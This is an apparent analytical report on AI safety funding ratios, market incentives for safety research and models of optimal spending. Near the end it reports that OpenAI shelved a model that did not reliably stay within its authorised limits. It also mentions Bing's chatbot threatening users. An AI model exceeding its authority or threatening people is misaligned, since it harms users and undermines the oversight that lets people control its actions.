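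Investors also use the word "safety" for commercial products. Paladin Capital Group's *Safety Tech Market Value Exceeded $1 Billion in 2025* (2025) counts more than $927 million of venture capital for "AI Safety, Security and Assurance". Adding this money to philanthropic giving would be a mistake, because most of it is probably in the private investment total already. Paladin's category also includes companies that build models with guardrails, so some of the money may pay for ordinary model development. Adding it would cut the 2025 ratio from 500 to 1 to about 190 to 1.

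After choosing a definition, a researcher still has to sort the grants. A keyword search is quick but finds many irrelevant projects, so the Federation of American Scientists sorted a sample of the NSF grants it studied by hand. Hand-sorting is more accurate, but a small sample can make the ratio too high or too low.

A language model could classify every grant, but even a fairly accurate one may overstate safety funding, because safety grants are rare. Suppose that 60 out of 1,000 AI grants are for safety. A model correctly identifies 54 of them but mislabels 5% of the other 940, or 47 grants, as safety grants. It would report 101 safety grants instead of 60. If all the grants were the same size, the ratio of private investment to safety funding would be about 40% too low. Checking a random sample by hand would show how often the model is wrong, so that the total could be corrected.

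Funders also change their records. The 2025 grant total listed for Coefficient Giving's second fund for global catastrophic risks soon fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Manifund thinks Coefficient Giving changed the date or category of some grants. This raised the ratio of US private investment in AI to safety and ethics funding only slightly, from 495:1 to 505:1, but a change of that size would matter more for a smaller funder.

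### Missing money and double counting

Companies' unpublished spending on their own safety work is probably the largest omission. Adding the rough estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic alone lowers the 2025 ratio from 500:1 to between 100:1 and 300:1. A ratio that leaves out internal spending can be accurate for outside funding, but it is too high for safety work as a whole.

Outsiders can't easily judge the scale of this work from its results either. AI News reports that, according to Stanford HAI, companies test their models for safety but rarely disclose the tests in a common form. In Stanford's table of responsible AI benchmarks, only one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two benchmarks.

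The funding estimate also omits small funders. Trace covers more than 800 funders, while Manifund's summary table has 13. Public records are incomplete even for some well-known funds. The Long-Term Future Fund's database, for example, is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million, 14% of everything the fund has given. These gaps make the ratio too high, though probably not by much, because a few large funders provide most of the money.

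Double counting makes the ratio too low. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) makes some of its grants through Manifund's website, including $2.77 million in the first ten months of 2026. Manifund's own total for those months was $7.05 million, so more than a third of that may also appear in AISTOF's total. The Long-Term Future Fund also put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, so adding up what both funds paid out counts that money twice.

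These overlaps are small compared with the whole field. Removing $50 million from expected giving in 2026, far more than these two cases involve, would raise the ratio of capex to giving only from 390:1 to 400:1.

Treating commitments as payments causes a larger error in the same direction. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. That averages €7 million to €17 million a year, so counting the full pledge in 2026 would overstate his funding for that year by a factor of three to seven. The OpenAI Foundation had paid out about a quarter of its $815 million in announced commitments by late September.

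Figures for AI investment can have the same problem, because companies announce data centres years before they build them. The four companies' capital spending forecasts for 2026 are much firmer, since they had already spent most of the money by the end of September.

Counting donated computing at its stated value can also make the ratio too low. Nvidia valued its five-year pledge to British researchers at $250 million, and Manifund leaves the pledge out of its totals. Adding one year's share, a fifth of the pledge, to the expected 2026 total would lower the ratio of capex to funding from 390 to 1 to about 380 to 1. Adding the whole pledge would lower it to about 340 to 1. If the computing costs Nvidia much less than its stated value, even the smaller adjustment is too large. But researchers who would otherwise have paid the market price might reasonably value the computing at that price.

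### Choosing the investment figure

The ratio varies almost threefold depending on which investment total is compared with the $566 million of philanthropic giving in 2025. Crunchbase's $211 billion of AI company funding gives about 370 to 1, Stanford HAI's worldwide private investment gives 610 to 1, and Stanford HAI's wider total for corporate investment gives about 1,030 to 1.

Business Standard's *AI investment hits $800 billion, India emerges as key applications hub* reports a still larger estimate from the investment firm SenseAI Ventures, which puts global AI investment at $800 billion in 2025. That would make the ratio about 1,400 to 1. The firm's managing partner describes venture capital, private equity, debt and companies' own money all flowing into AI. Adding these together can count the same money several times, so the ratio is probably too high.

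The ratio for 2025 ranges from about 70 to 1 to about 1,600 to 1, a more than twentyfold difference, depending on which estimates are used. The lowest ratio divides Crunchbase's total by the sum of philanthropic giving and the high estimate of internal safety spending. The highest divides SenseAI's total by $508 million, the lower estimate of philanthropic giving.

An investment figure is also easy to attach to the wrong period. Business Standard reports $226 billion in venture funding for AI in all of 2025, while Entrepreneur Middle East reports that AI companies raised $226 billion in the first three months of 2026.

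Even an accurate investment total can be a poor comparison for research grants, because most AI capital spending pays for chips, buildings and other equipment, while safety grants largely pay for people. OpenAI and Anthropic spent $23.1 billion on computing in 2025, which is only about 41 times philanthropic safety giving. This comes closer to comparing research with research, but it is still rough. The $23.1 billion includes the cost of serving customers, which makes the ratio too high, but it leaves out salaries and other developers' spending, which makes the ratio too low.

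Grants from a single public funder are easier to compare. The NSF spent an estimated $64 million on robustness and interpretability, about 8% of its spending on all AI research. US private investment in AI was about 4,500 times that $64 million. The NSF gives these subjects a fairly substantial share, but its whole AI budget is tiny compared with private investment.

An estimate of how much society spends on making AI more powerful and widely used should include the chips and buildings in data centres, which are a large part of that spending. But including them makes the gap look too wide when the aim is to judge whether enough researchers are working on safety.

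### Tracing published ratios

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report 2025* estimates that 11 major American safety organisations would spend $133 million in 2025, less than "frontier labs burn in a day". For that to be true, the labs would need to spend more than $48.5 billion a year.

The launch essay does not list the laboratories or their spending. OpenAI and Anthropic's computing bills averaged about $63 million a day in 2025, so the $133 million would have paid for about two days of their computing. Adding their salaries and the AI spending of Google, Meta and xAI could easily bring the daily total above $133 million. The claim is plausible for the industry's leading developers combined, but published figures do not confirm it for OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

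The comparison sounds more extreme than it is because it sets a year of safety spending against a day of laboratory spending. It implies a yearly ratio of at least 365 to 1, which is lower than the 500 to 1 for philanthropic giving and US private investment. The safety figure of $133 million is also narrow, since it is less than a quarter of philanthropic safety giving in 2025 and leaves out government institutes and the laboratories' own safety teams.

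The unsigned wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* attributes an even larger ratio, 10,000 to 1, to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, but gives no quotation or date. Next to the ratio, the page compares more than $100 billion of company spending on advanced AI with about $10 million of public-sector safety research, which works out to 10,000 to 1.

The $10 million is a poor measure of safety research because it matches the page's figure for the American AI safety institute (now CAISI) alone. The same page estimates total safety funding at $250 million to $400 million a year. Dividing the $100 billion by that total gives a ratio of between 250 to 1 and 400 to 1. Without Russell's original words, it is unclear whether he was comparing company spending with all safety research or only with public funding, so the ratio based on $10 million can't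 be reliably quoted as his estimate for the whole field.

The page's total has problems too. Its figure for government spending, about $160 million, combines $10 million for the United States, $100 million for Britain and $50 million for Canada. But Canada's money covers five years, so the page appears to add a five-year budget to yearly funding. It also lists Coefficient Giving, under its old name, at roughly $10 million a year, far below the $168 million the funder says it committed in 2024.

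Updating only one side of the 10,000 to 1 ratio would make it more misleading. Fortune (2026) reports that analysts expected US capital expenditure on AI to exceed $600 billion in 2026. Dividing that by the old $10 million gives 60,000 to 1, which would suggest that the gap had grown sixfold, even though philanthropic safety funding was on course to triple that year.

Another page on the same wiki, *Safety Spending at Scale*, puts the ratio between roughly 100 to 1 and 150 to 1. It also uses more than $100 billion for AI investment but estimates safety spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year. Those inputs give a ratio between about 80 to 1 and 140 to 1. The two pages' ratios differ by around a hundredfold, nearly all of it because they count different things as safety spending, since their investment figures are almost the same.

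### Counting researchers and papers

Counting people avoids having to compare spending on salaries with spending on chips. The newest broad count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), posted on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. It measures staff in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. *Safety Research & Resources* uses the post to estimate that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on governance and policy.

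Most of the organisations are small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 31 staff at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, two of the best-known independent groups that test AI models.

The total of 1,100 depends on some questionable choices. One commenter, who works at CFI, a research centre that studies a broad range of AI topics, objected that the post counts 25 people there although perhaps a quarter of the centre's work is relevant. Counting everyone at such centres would overstate the safety workforce, but the post's author replied that he had estimated the relevant share for each organisation. The commenter also asked why the post includes Google DeepMind but leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes the workforce look too small.

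The number of researchers who make AI more capable is even less certain. *Safety Research & Resources* suggests 30,000 to 100,000 worldwide, based on the growth of companies such as OpenAI and on attendance at research conferences. Neither is a good proxy, because many OpenAI employees work in sales or administration, and conference audiences include students and safety researchers.

If these numbers are right, there are 27 to 91 capability researchers for every person working on safety. Adding the 200 to 800 safety staff assumed earlier for OpenAI and Anthropic lowers the ratio to between 16 and 77 to 1. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that several thousand people work on major AI risks, including those at laboratories and universities. If the total is 3,000, the ratio would be between 10 and 33 to 1.

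The money ratio is in the hundreds while the staffing ratio is in the tens, partly because capability researchers use far more equipment. Worldwide private investment in 2025 works out at $3.4 million to $11.5 million per capability researcher, compared with about $515,000 in philanthropic safety giving for each of the 1,100 people in the safety count. These figures are not budgets per person, since much of the money goes to other people and purposes.

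The safety workforce is still growing, but more slowly. The wiki's figures rise from about 400 in 2022 to 650 in 2023 (up 63%), 900 in 2024 (up 38%) and 1,100 in 2025 (up 22%). The page describes this as consistent growth of more than 25% a year, which is not true of the latest year. The slowdown came before the large increase in philanthropic funding expected for 2026, and newly funded organisations will take time to hire.

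Safety also accounts for a small share of AI research, at only 1 to 3% of publications according to *Safety Research & Resources*. This estimate is weak because the source doesn't define a safety paper or explain how the papers were counted. It also counts a short workshop paper the same as a major study.

Publication habits can also distort the share. Companies have commercial reasons to keep methods for building better models secret, but publishing safety work may improve their reputation. If they publish a larger proportion of their safety research than of their other research, a count of papers will make the gap look too small. A keyword count also depends on wording, since researchers can describe a paper on making models more reliable as either safety or performance work.

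### What a sound comparison should state

A funding ratio is only useful if another person can reproduce it and see what it leaves out. At a minimum, its author should state:

- the year and place covered by each side, and the exchange rate if the currencies differ
- whether AI investment means private deals, capex, research spending or some combination, and how the author removed any overlap
- which funders are on the safety side, and whether company safety teams are included, left out or estimated
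- what counts as safety or ethics research, with examples of borderline projects and how the author sorted them
- whether the amounts are forecasts, commitments or payments, and how the author spread grants over several years
- how much of the funding is computing or other in-kind support, and who set its value

When one of these inputs is a guess, a range is better than a single ratio. For 2025, it would be reasonable to say that worldwide private AI investment was about 610 times the giving of the main philanthropic funders of AI safety, broadly defined, with the caveat that the safety total includes some multi-year commitments and leaves out government funding and companies' own safety teams.

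## Do markets underfund AI safety and ethics research?

Markets probably underfund AI safety and ethics research when most of the benefit goes to people other than the company paying for it. AI companies have good commercial reasons to make their products reliable, and a lot of safety research helps with that. They have much less reason to study disasters whose damages they could never pay, harm to people who aren't their customers, or problems that all developers share. Economic theory predicts this pattern, but there are almost no direct studies of how AI companies decide what to spend on safety.

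### Why a large ratio proves little

Worldwide private AI investment in 2025 was about 610 times what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety. Much of that investment pays for hardware that safety researchers often don't need. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). By contrast, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that researchers can improve interpretability methods without using the largest models. If training costs tripled next year and safety grants stayed the same, the ratio would rise sharply even though no safety researcher had lost funding. The new models might be more dangerous and so need more safety research, but the ratio doesn't measure danger.

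A better test of underfunding is what the next dollar would achieve. By that test, a large field can be short of money when a small one isn't. For example, a field that gets $5 million a year may have already funded every good proposal, while one that gets $500 million has just turned down a $1 million project that would have prevented $5 million of harm.

The same test shows when a market will spend too little. A company stops funding research when the last dollar brings in only a dollar. If it keeps a quarter of the benefit, that last dollar is worth $4 to society as a whole, so projects worth $2 or $3 per dollar spent go unfunded.

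A benefit to outsiders does not by itself mean that markets underfund safety research, though. If a safety test costs a developer $1 million, saves it $3 million and saves everyone else $10 million, the developer will run the test anyway. A market failure also requires that the developer's own share of the benefit be too small to cover the cost.

### Research that rivals can use

Two economists set out the classic argument for why companies underfund research. Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that a company can rarely profit from every use of its basic research, because many of those uses are in industries where it sells nothing. Kenneth Arrow added in 1962 that passing on a finding costs almost nothing. Society gains most if everyone can use the finding for free, but then the company that paid for it earns little. A published safety method is close to what economists call a public good, because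 one developer can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily stop others from using it.

Suppose a laboratory could spend $20 million to develop a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, and the method would be worth $10 million to each of five developers, including the laboratory itself. Society would gain a net $30 million, but if the laboratory couldn't charge the other developers, it would lose $10 million and so have no commercial reason to do the research.

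*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists these spillovers and the large upfront cost of safety research among the reasons leading AI developers do too little of it. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although he says the company did not fund his research.

The argument assumes that findings become public. A laboratory could capture more of the benefit by keeping its method secret and advertising a safer product. But then each of the other four developers would have to spend $20 million to learn the same thing, and a careless developer might not bother. There is also a good reason for some secrecy, since Delaney and his co-authors note that research on resisting attacks can help attackers if a company publishes it.

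In practice, AI companies publish a good deal of safety research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. By their count, 18% of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 13% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. The exact shares are uncertain because an AI model helped sort the papers, but spillovers clearly haven't stopped companies from funding and publishing safety work.

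Companies may fund some safety research partly because it helps them hire. Delaney and colleagues suggest that impressive interpretability papers attract skilled researchers, which benefits the company even if rivals use the findings. This motive favors research that other scientists admire and does little to encourage dull but useful work, such as repeating another laboratory's safety tests.

### Harm to people outside the deal

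An AI company sells an image generator, and a customer uses it to make sexual images of someone without their consent. The company gets its fee and the customer gets the images, while the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. The 2026 safety report uses this case as an example of an externality, meaning harm that the product's price doesn't reflect. The company has the least reason to prevent such harm when it is spread across many people, appears years later or is hard to trace to a particular product.

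The argument applies especially to AI ethics research. Employers buy hiring software, but the software may treat applicants unfairly. Applicants usually can't tell why they were rejected, and the employer may never learn that it turned away good candidates. Hospitals and insurers choose health software, but its mistakes affect patients. In each case the customer could be satisfied with a product that harms other people, so the seller gains little from studying the harm.

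Some fairness research is profitable, however. A company whose voice assistant misunderstands people with certain accents loses those people as customers, so it gains by fixing the problem. Amazon, which sells a voice assistant, helped fund research of this kind.

Strauss and his co-authors found that, at the institutions they studied, only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias, as one would expect from the argument. Another of their findings fits the argument less well. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. Academics don't have to protect a product, so commercial motives can't explain all of the neglect. Lack of data is probably another cause, since companies share few of their records of how people use their systems.

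Some possible harms are too large for any company to pay for. For example, a developer worth $10 billion might have a model that could cause a $100 billion accident. A precaution that cuts the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to society, but only $100 million to the developer, because it can't lose more than it owns. If the precaution costs $300 million, the developer will skip it, even if courts would order it to pay for all the damage.

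Trout argues that markets give companies more reason to prevent accidents involving their own products and customers than to prevent catastrophes that strike outsiders. A company may also take fewer precautions if it expects the government to rescue it, although the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the evidence for this effect in other industries mixed.

Ethics harms are more often small for each person but spread across many people. A biased hiring tool may cost each of 50,000 applicants a few hundred dollars in lost opportunities. The company could afford to pay them all, but hardly any would find it worthwhile to bring a claim.

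### Safety that buyers can't see

Car buyers can compare crash test ratings, so a manufacturer that builds a safer car can charge more for it. Buyers of AI have much less information. Developers know which problems arose during training and how their models performed in internal tests, but much of this never becomes public.

Public test scores can mislead buyers too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing a conspiracy theory, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. A hospital choosing by test score would see no reason to pay more for a model without these errors, so a developer would earn nothing extra from that hospital by spending money to prevent them.

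A company can respond by publishing its own safety evaluations, but it has an incentive to choose tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass. Delaney and his co-authors therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists support evaluation research regardless of how much companies do themselves.

Large customers can partly protect themselves by testing a product before they buy it. A bank that tests a chatbot on 10,000 questions will soon notice if one answer in 50 is wrong. But it will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million uses, because the test has only about a 1% chance of triggering it. The market therefore rewards companies much more reliably for fixing frequent errors than for preventing rare disasters.

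### Races between developers

AI companies also compete to release better models first. The 2025 safety report explains that being first could be very valuable because training a leading model costs a great deal, while using it to answer each query costs little. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, cost an estimated $40 million to train and is thought to have cost a few cents per query. A company that gets ahead can serve a large market cheaply, so companies may be tempted to cut testing that would delay a launch.

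*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.5 has a 50% chance of causing one.

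A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a rival's success depends on "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two bitter rivals (enmity 1) each have a capability between 0 and 1, but neither knows its own or the other's. If one of them lowers its safety level by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. The value of winning instead of losing is its safety level multiplied by the enmity. The drawback is an extra point of disaster risk whenever it would have won anyway, which is half the time. A rival therefore benefits from cutting safety until its safety level falls to 0.5.

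With five teams, each would win only a fifth of the time, so each loses less by cutting safety, and the safety level falls to 0.2. In general, the safety level is the range of capability divided by the enmity and by the number of teams, capped at 1.

The table uses the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived and keeps the range of capability at 1.

| Number of teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | Disaster risk if each team knows only its own | Disaster risk if all teams know everyone's |
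|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race hurts the teams themselves. If the two bitter rivals both chose full safety, each would win half the time without a disaster, for an average payoff of 0.5. By racing, each averages only 0.25. Neither can fix this by becoming careful alone, because it would then usually lose.

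In every row, the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If each team already knows its own, learning its rivals' capabilities doesn't increase the risk in these examples, and it reduces the risk at the lower level of enmity. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Between bitter rivals, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

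These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has a single winner and finish line, whereas real developers release new models every few months and often catch up with each other. The model also concerns precautions rather than research budgets. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest steering research towards technical approaches where taking risks gains a team little. In the model, this means widening the range of capability, so that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. For five bitter rivals without any information, doubling the range lowers the risk from 80% to 60%. A race can therefore make safety research more valuable to society while leaving each racer less willing to spend time on it.

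### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which safety is profitable. One company provides a language model, and several competing firms build it into their services. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly.

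The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each agency chooses how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

Everyone tries to maximise profit at each step, given what has already happened. More safety data reduces accidents, though each additional example helps less than the last. The provider's data helps all the agencies, but each agency's own data suits its business better.

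The provider may invest too little because it pays to train the model before it negotiates fees with the agencies, and each agency can then bargain for part of the benefit. Suppose the two sides split the gains equally, the agencies pay by subscription, and the provider must collect four times as much data to make the model twice as useful to them. If the agencies still add some training of their own, the provider will collect only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to collect more, but their separate negotiations don't achieve that.

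In this case the chatbots end up just as safe, because each agency aims for a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider has left undone. The waste comes from several agencies paying for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. Low investment by the provider makes the chatbots less safe only if the provider still does so much that the agencies add nothing.

Competing agencies tend to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A safer agency has lower costs and can win customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. But the industry's profit is a poor measure of what is good for society. The table compares the agencies' target with three possible ideals, using Tsoy's formulas for five agencies and assuming that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents.

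| What the ideal level maximises | Agencies' target if their services are moderately similar | Agencies' target if their services are very similar |
|---|---|---|
| The industry's profit | 53% above the ideal | 91% above the ideal |
| Profit plus customers' gains from the service, leaving out harm from accidents | 3% below the ideal | 9% above the ideal |
| The same, with uncompensated harm to customers included | 28% below the ideal | 20% below the ideal |

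"Moderately similar" and "very similar" are 0.5 and 0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical. The last row assumes that safety training reduces the uncompensated harm by as much as it reduces the agencies' own accident costs. With that harm included, the agencies invest too little in both cases. Tsoy leaves the harm out of his main measure of welfare and adds it in an appendix, where he also shows that including it doesn't always raise the ideal level.

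More competition doesn't always improve safety. It gives each agency a reason to outdo its rivals, but it also lowers profits, which reduces what the agencies gain from investing. In the model, each agency's target falls as more agencies enter the market.

Tsoy's model deals with everyday errors that a company can reduce by collecting more data, and Tsoy doesn't claim that it covers catastrophic risks. It assumes that the agencies are alike and that none can use AI to drive the others out of business. The main version has only one provider. In an appendix, Tsoy argues that additional providers would lower the fees without changing the amount of safety training, but that version has no race to release a model first. The model also leaves out harm to people who aren't customers and research findings that a rival provider could copy. It is good evidence for how markets might handle a chatbot's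 bad legal advice, but weak evidence for how they would handle a disaster.

### The commercial case for safety

Customers often want the same things as safety researchers. A company won't let an AI agent handle its payments if the agent might send money to the wrong account, and a hospital won't knowingly buy a model that invents test results. As AI takes on more valuable work, the makers of unreliable models lose more revenue, because customers refuse to use those models for the most profitable tasks. On this view, safety spending will grow along with AI investment.

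The best example of safety research that also improves products is training with human feedback, the technique behind ChatGPT. It began partly as a safety measure and made chatbots far more helpful. Delaney and his co-authors sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback was the largest category, with 39% of the papers. Another 24% were on interpretability, 13% on robustness and 11% on safety evaluations.

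All four subjects have commercial uses. Interpretability can help engineers improve a model. Robustness opens up markets such as driverless cars and surgical robots, where customers and regulators demand very high reliability. Evaluations help a company persuade customers and officials that its products are safe.

Companies also lose money and trust when incidents happen. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users during its launch, which damaged the company's reputation. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* accepts that the long-term harm from losing users' trust may create a stronger incentive for safety than short-term competition would suggest. A serious accident could hurt the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident hurt nuclear power, so companies share an interest in preventing one, though each would still prefer the others to pay for prevention.

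Values may matter too. Delaney and his co-authors note that the founders of all three companies wanted to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The researchers left this motive out of their analysis because its effect on research priorities was unclear, and because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes rise.

This is a strong case for work on reliability, and the amounts may be large. By the rough estimate above, OpenAI and Anthropic together spend between $370 million and $2.4 billion a year on safety. The case is weaker when safety and usefulness conflict. A supply chain manager might want an AI agent that pursues its targets persistently and acquires whatever resources it needs. Safety researchers worry about those same tendencies in a more powerful system, but limiting them could make the product less valuable.

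### Which safety work pays for itself

Whether markets underfund safety therefore depends on the kind of work. The table sorts safety work by how much of the benefit is likely to go to the company paying for it. The ratings are judgements based on the arguments above, since nobody has measured these shares.

| Type of work | Who benefits | Share the payer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions reliably | Customers, who will pay for it | Most |
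| Stopping a chatbot from insulting or misleading customers | Customers and the company's reputation | Most |
| Interpretability | The company's engineers, and rivals if the company publishes | Some |
| Rigorous safety evaluations | The company if its model passes, and the public either way | Some |
| Testing for bias against people who aren't customers | Job applicants, patients and others | Little |
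| Making AI systems from different companies work together safely | Everyone who uses or meets them | Little |
| Preventing rare disasters | The whole of society | Very little |
| Studying whether a profitable feature harms people | The public, often at the company's expense | Possibly less than nothing |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the view that companies will do the research themselves. Strauss and his co-authors cite lawsuits alleging that Character.ai's chatbots were addictive by design and encouraged self-harm among teenagers. A company in that position could fund a study of whether its product makes people dependent, but even an inexpensive study could be a bad investment. If the study found that it does, the company might have to remove a popular feature and would have created evidence for the people suing it.

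In 2024 Delaney and his co-authors identified three research areas that companies had few incentives to fund: interactions between AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them. These areas accounted for three of the 80 papers. The prediction has since been partly contradicted for interactions between AI systems, because Google DeepMind is helping to fund the call for research on that subject, which is worth up to $10 million. But the other backers are public or philanthropic, and the whole sum is less than 0.05% of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on computing in 2025.

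### The direct evidence and two decisions from 2026

The 2025 safety report states that "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking". It relies instead on economic theory and comparisons with other industries that have high fixed costs. For example, early commercial airlines with thin profit margins sometimes skimped on safety procedures to keep their fares competitive. The comparison is useful but inexact. A crash harmed the airlines' own customers and was visible to everyone, so airlines arguably had stronger reasons to be careful than AI companies do. But leading AI companies can raise billions from investors, so they may feel less pressure to save money on safety.

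The 2026 edition is also cautious, saying that market forces "may" create a mismatch between what companies spend on reducing risk and what would be best for society. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds limited evidence on whether these work in the long term. A direct study would need companies' safety budgets, for instance to compare them before and after a rival's launch, but companies don't publish them.

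For now, the companies' public decisions are some of the best evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

This closely resembles the race model with public capabilities, in which the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic might reply that pausing alone would do little good if less careful companies carried on. That could well be true, but competition would still have made a company less willing to take a precaution it had once promised. The decision is weaker evidence about research funding, because a company that won't pause could still increase its safety budget, and might even do so to avoid falling behind.

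OpenAI's decision in September suggests that AI companies do not always put speed first, even when they are racing each other. The company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up sales, at least for a time, and risked letting its rivals catch up.

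But a model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product. A customer who asks an AI agent to tidy a database doesn't want it to change the company's payroll as well. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to wait, on top of any concern for the public, and its decision fits the view that markets reward reliability. The decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that served its customers well but endangered other people. That would be a harder test, especially with a rival close behind. Anthropic's new policy allows the company to carry on in that situation.

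## How much would it make sense to spend?

Estimates of what the United States should spend on AI safety range from $26 million a year, for a small government testing centre, to several trillion dollars a year, to reduce the risk of human extinction. The largest figures come from a model by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University. They depend on a guess about how well the spending works, and they appear to count only about a tenth of its cost. The case for spending around $1 billion a year requires much weaker assumptions, and that amount is still more than ten times a rough estimate of what the NSF and CAISI spend now.

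### Jones's rule

US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they write safety rules. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values removing a 1% risk that AI kills everyone at $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per head. But money may not remove the risk, so the right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending would reduce it.

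In Jones's model, people give up some consumption now to lower a one-off risk of extinction later. They should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much in lost consumption as it gains them in safety. This gives a simple condition:

s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and 1 − s is the share left for consumption. The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

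Jones's lower-bound example uses an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 implies that the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion, so 1.8% is about $560 billion a year.

With an elasticity of 0.01, spending 1% more would lower a 1% risk only to 0.9999%. Jones calls this elasticity plausible but has no data to support it. If the true elasticity were 0.0001, the same calculation would give spending of 0.018% of GDP, or less than $6 billion.

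### The full model

The simple rule leaves out that both the elasticity and the remaining risk change as spending rises. The full version therefore needs a curve that links the two:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. Each of N people spends x, and α measures how effective the spending is. To set α, Jones assumes in his baseline that spending a year of the country's GDP on the problem would remove half of the removable risk. Two years' GDP would then remove three quarters, and three years' GDP would remove seven eighths.

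The other baseline values are:

- a 1% risk of extinction if nobody spends anything
- a removable share of one half
- ten years until the danger arrives
- a value of $10 million for a life today, less for the shorter life remaining in ten years
- no value for future generations

With these values, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then changes one value at a time.

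| Case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count as much as one extra population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

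Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The average result was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the simulations gave at least 1%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. He told Gilson, "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

The simulations show how the answer varies across the values Jones allowed, so they don't establish a 65% chance that spending 1% of GDP is right. For instance, he treated every risk between 0% and 2% as equally likely, and someone who thought risks near zero were more likely would get lower results.

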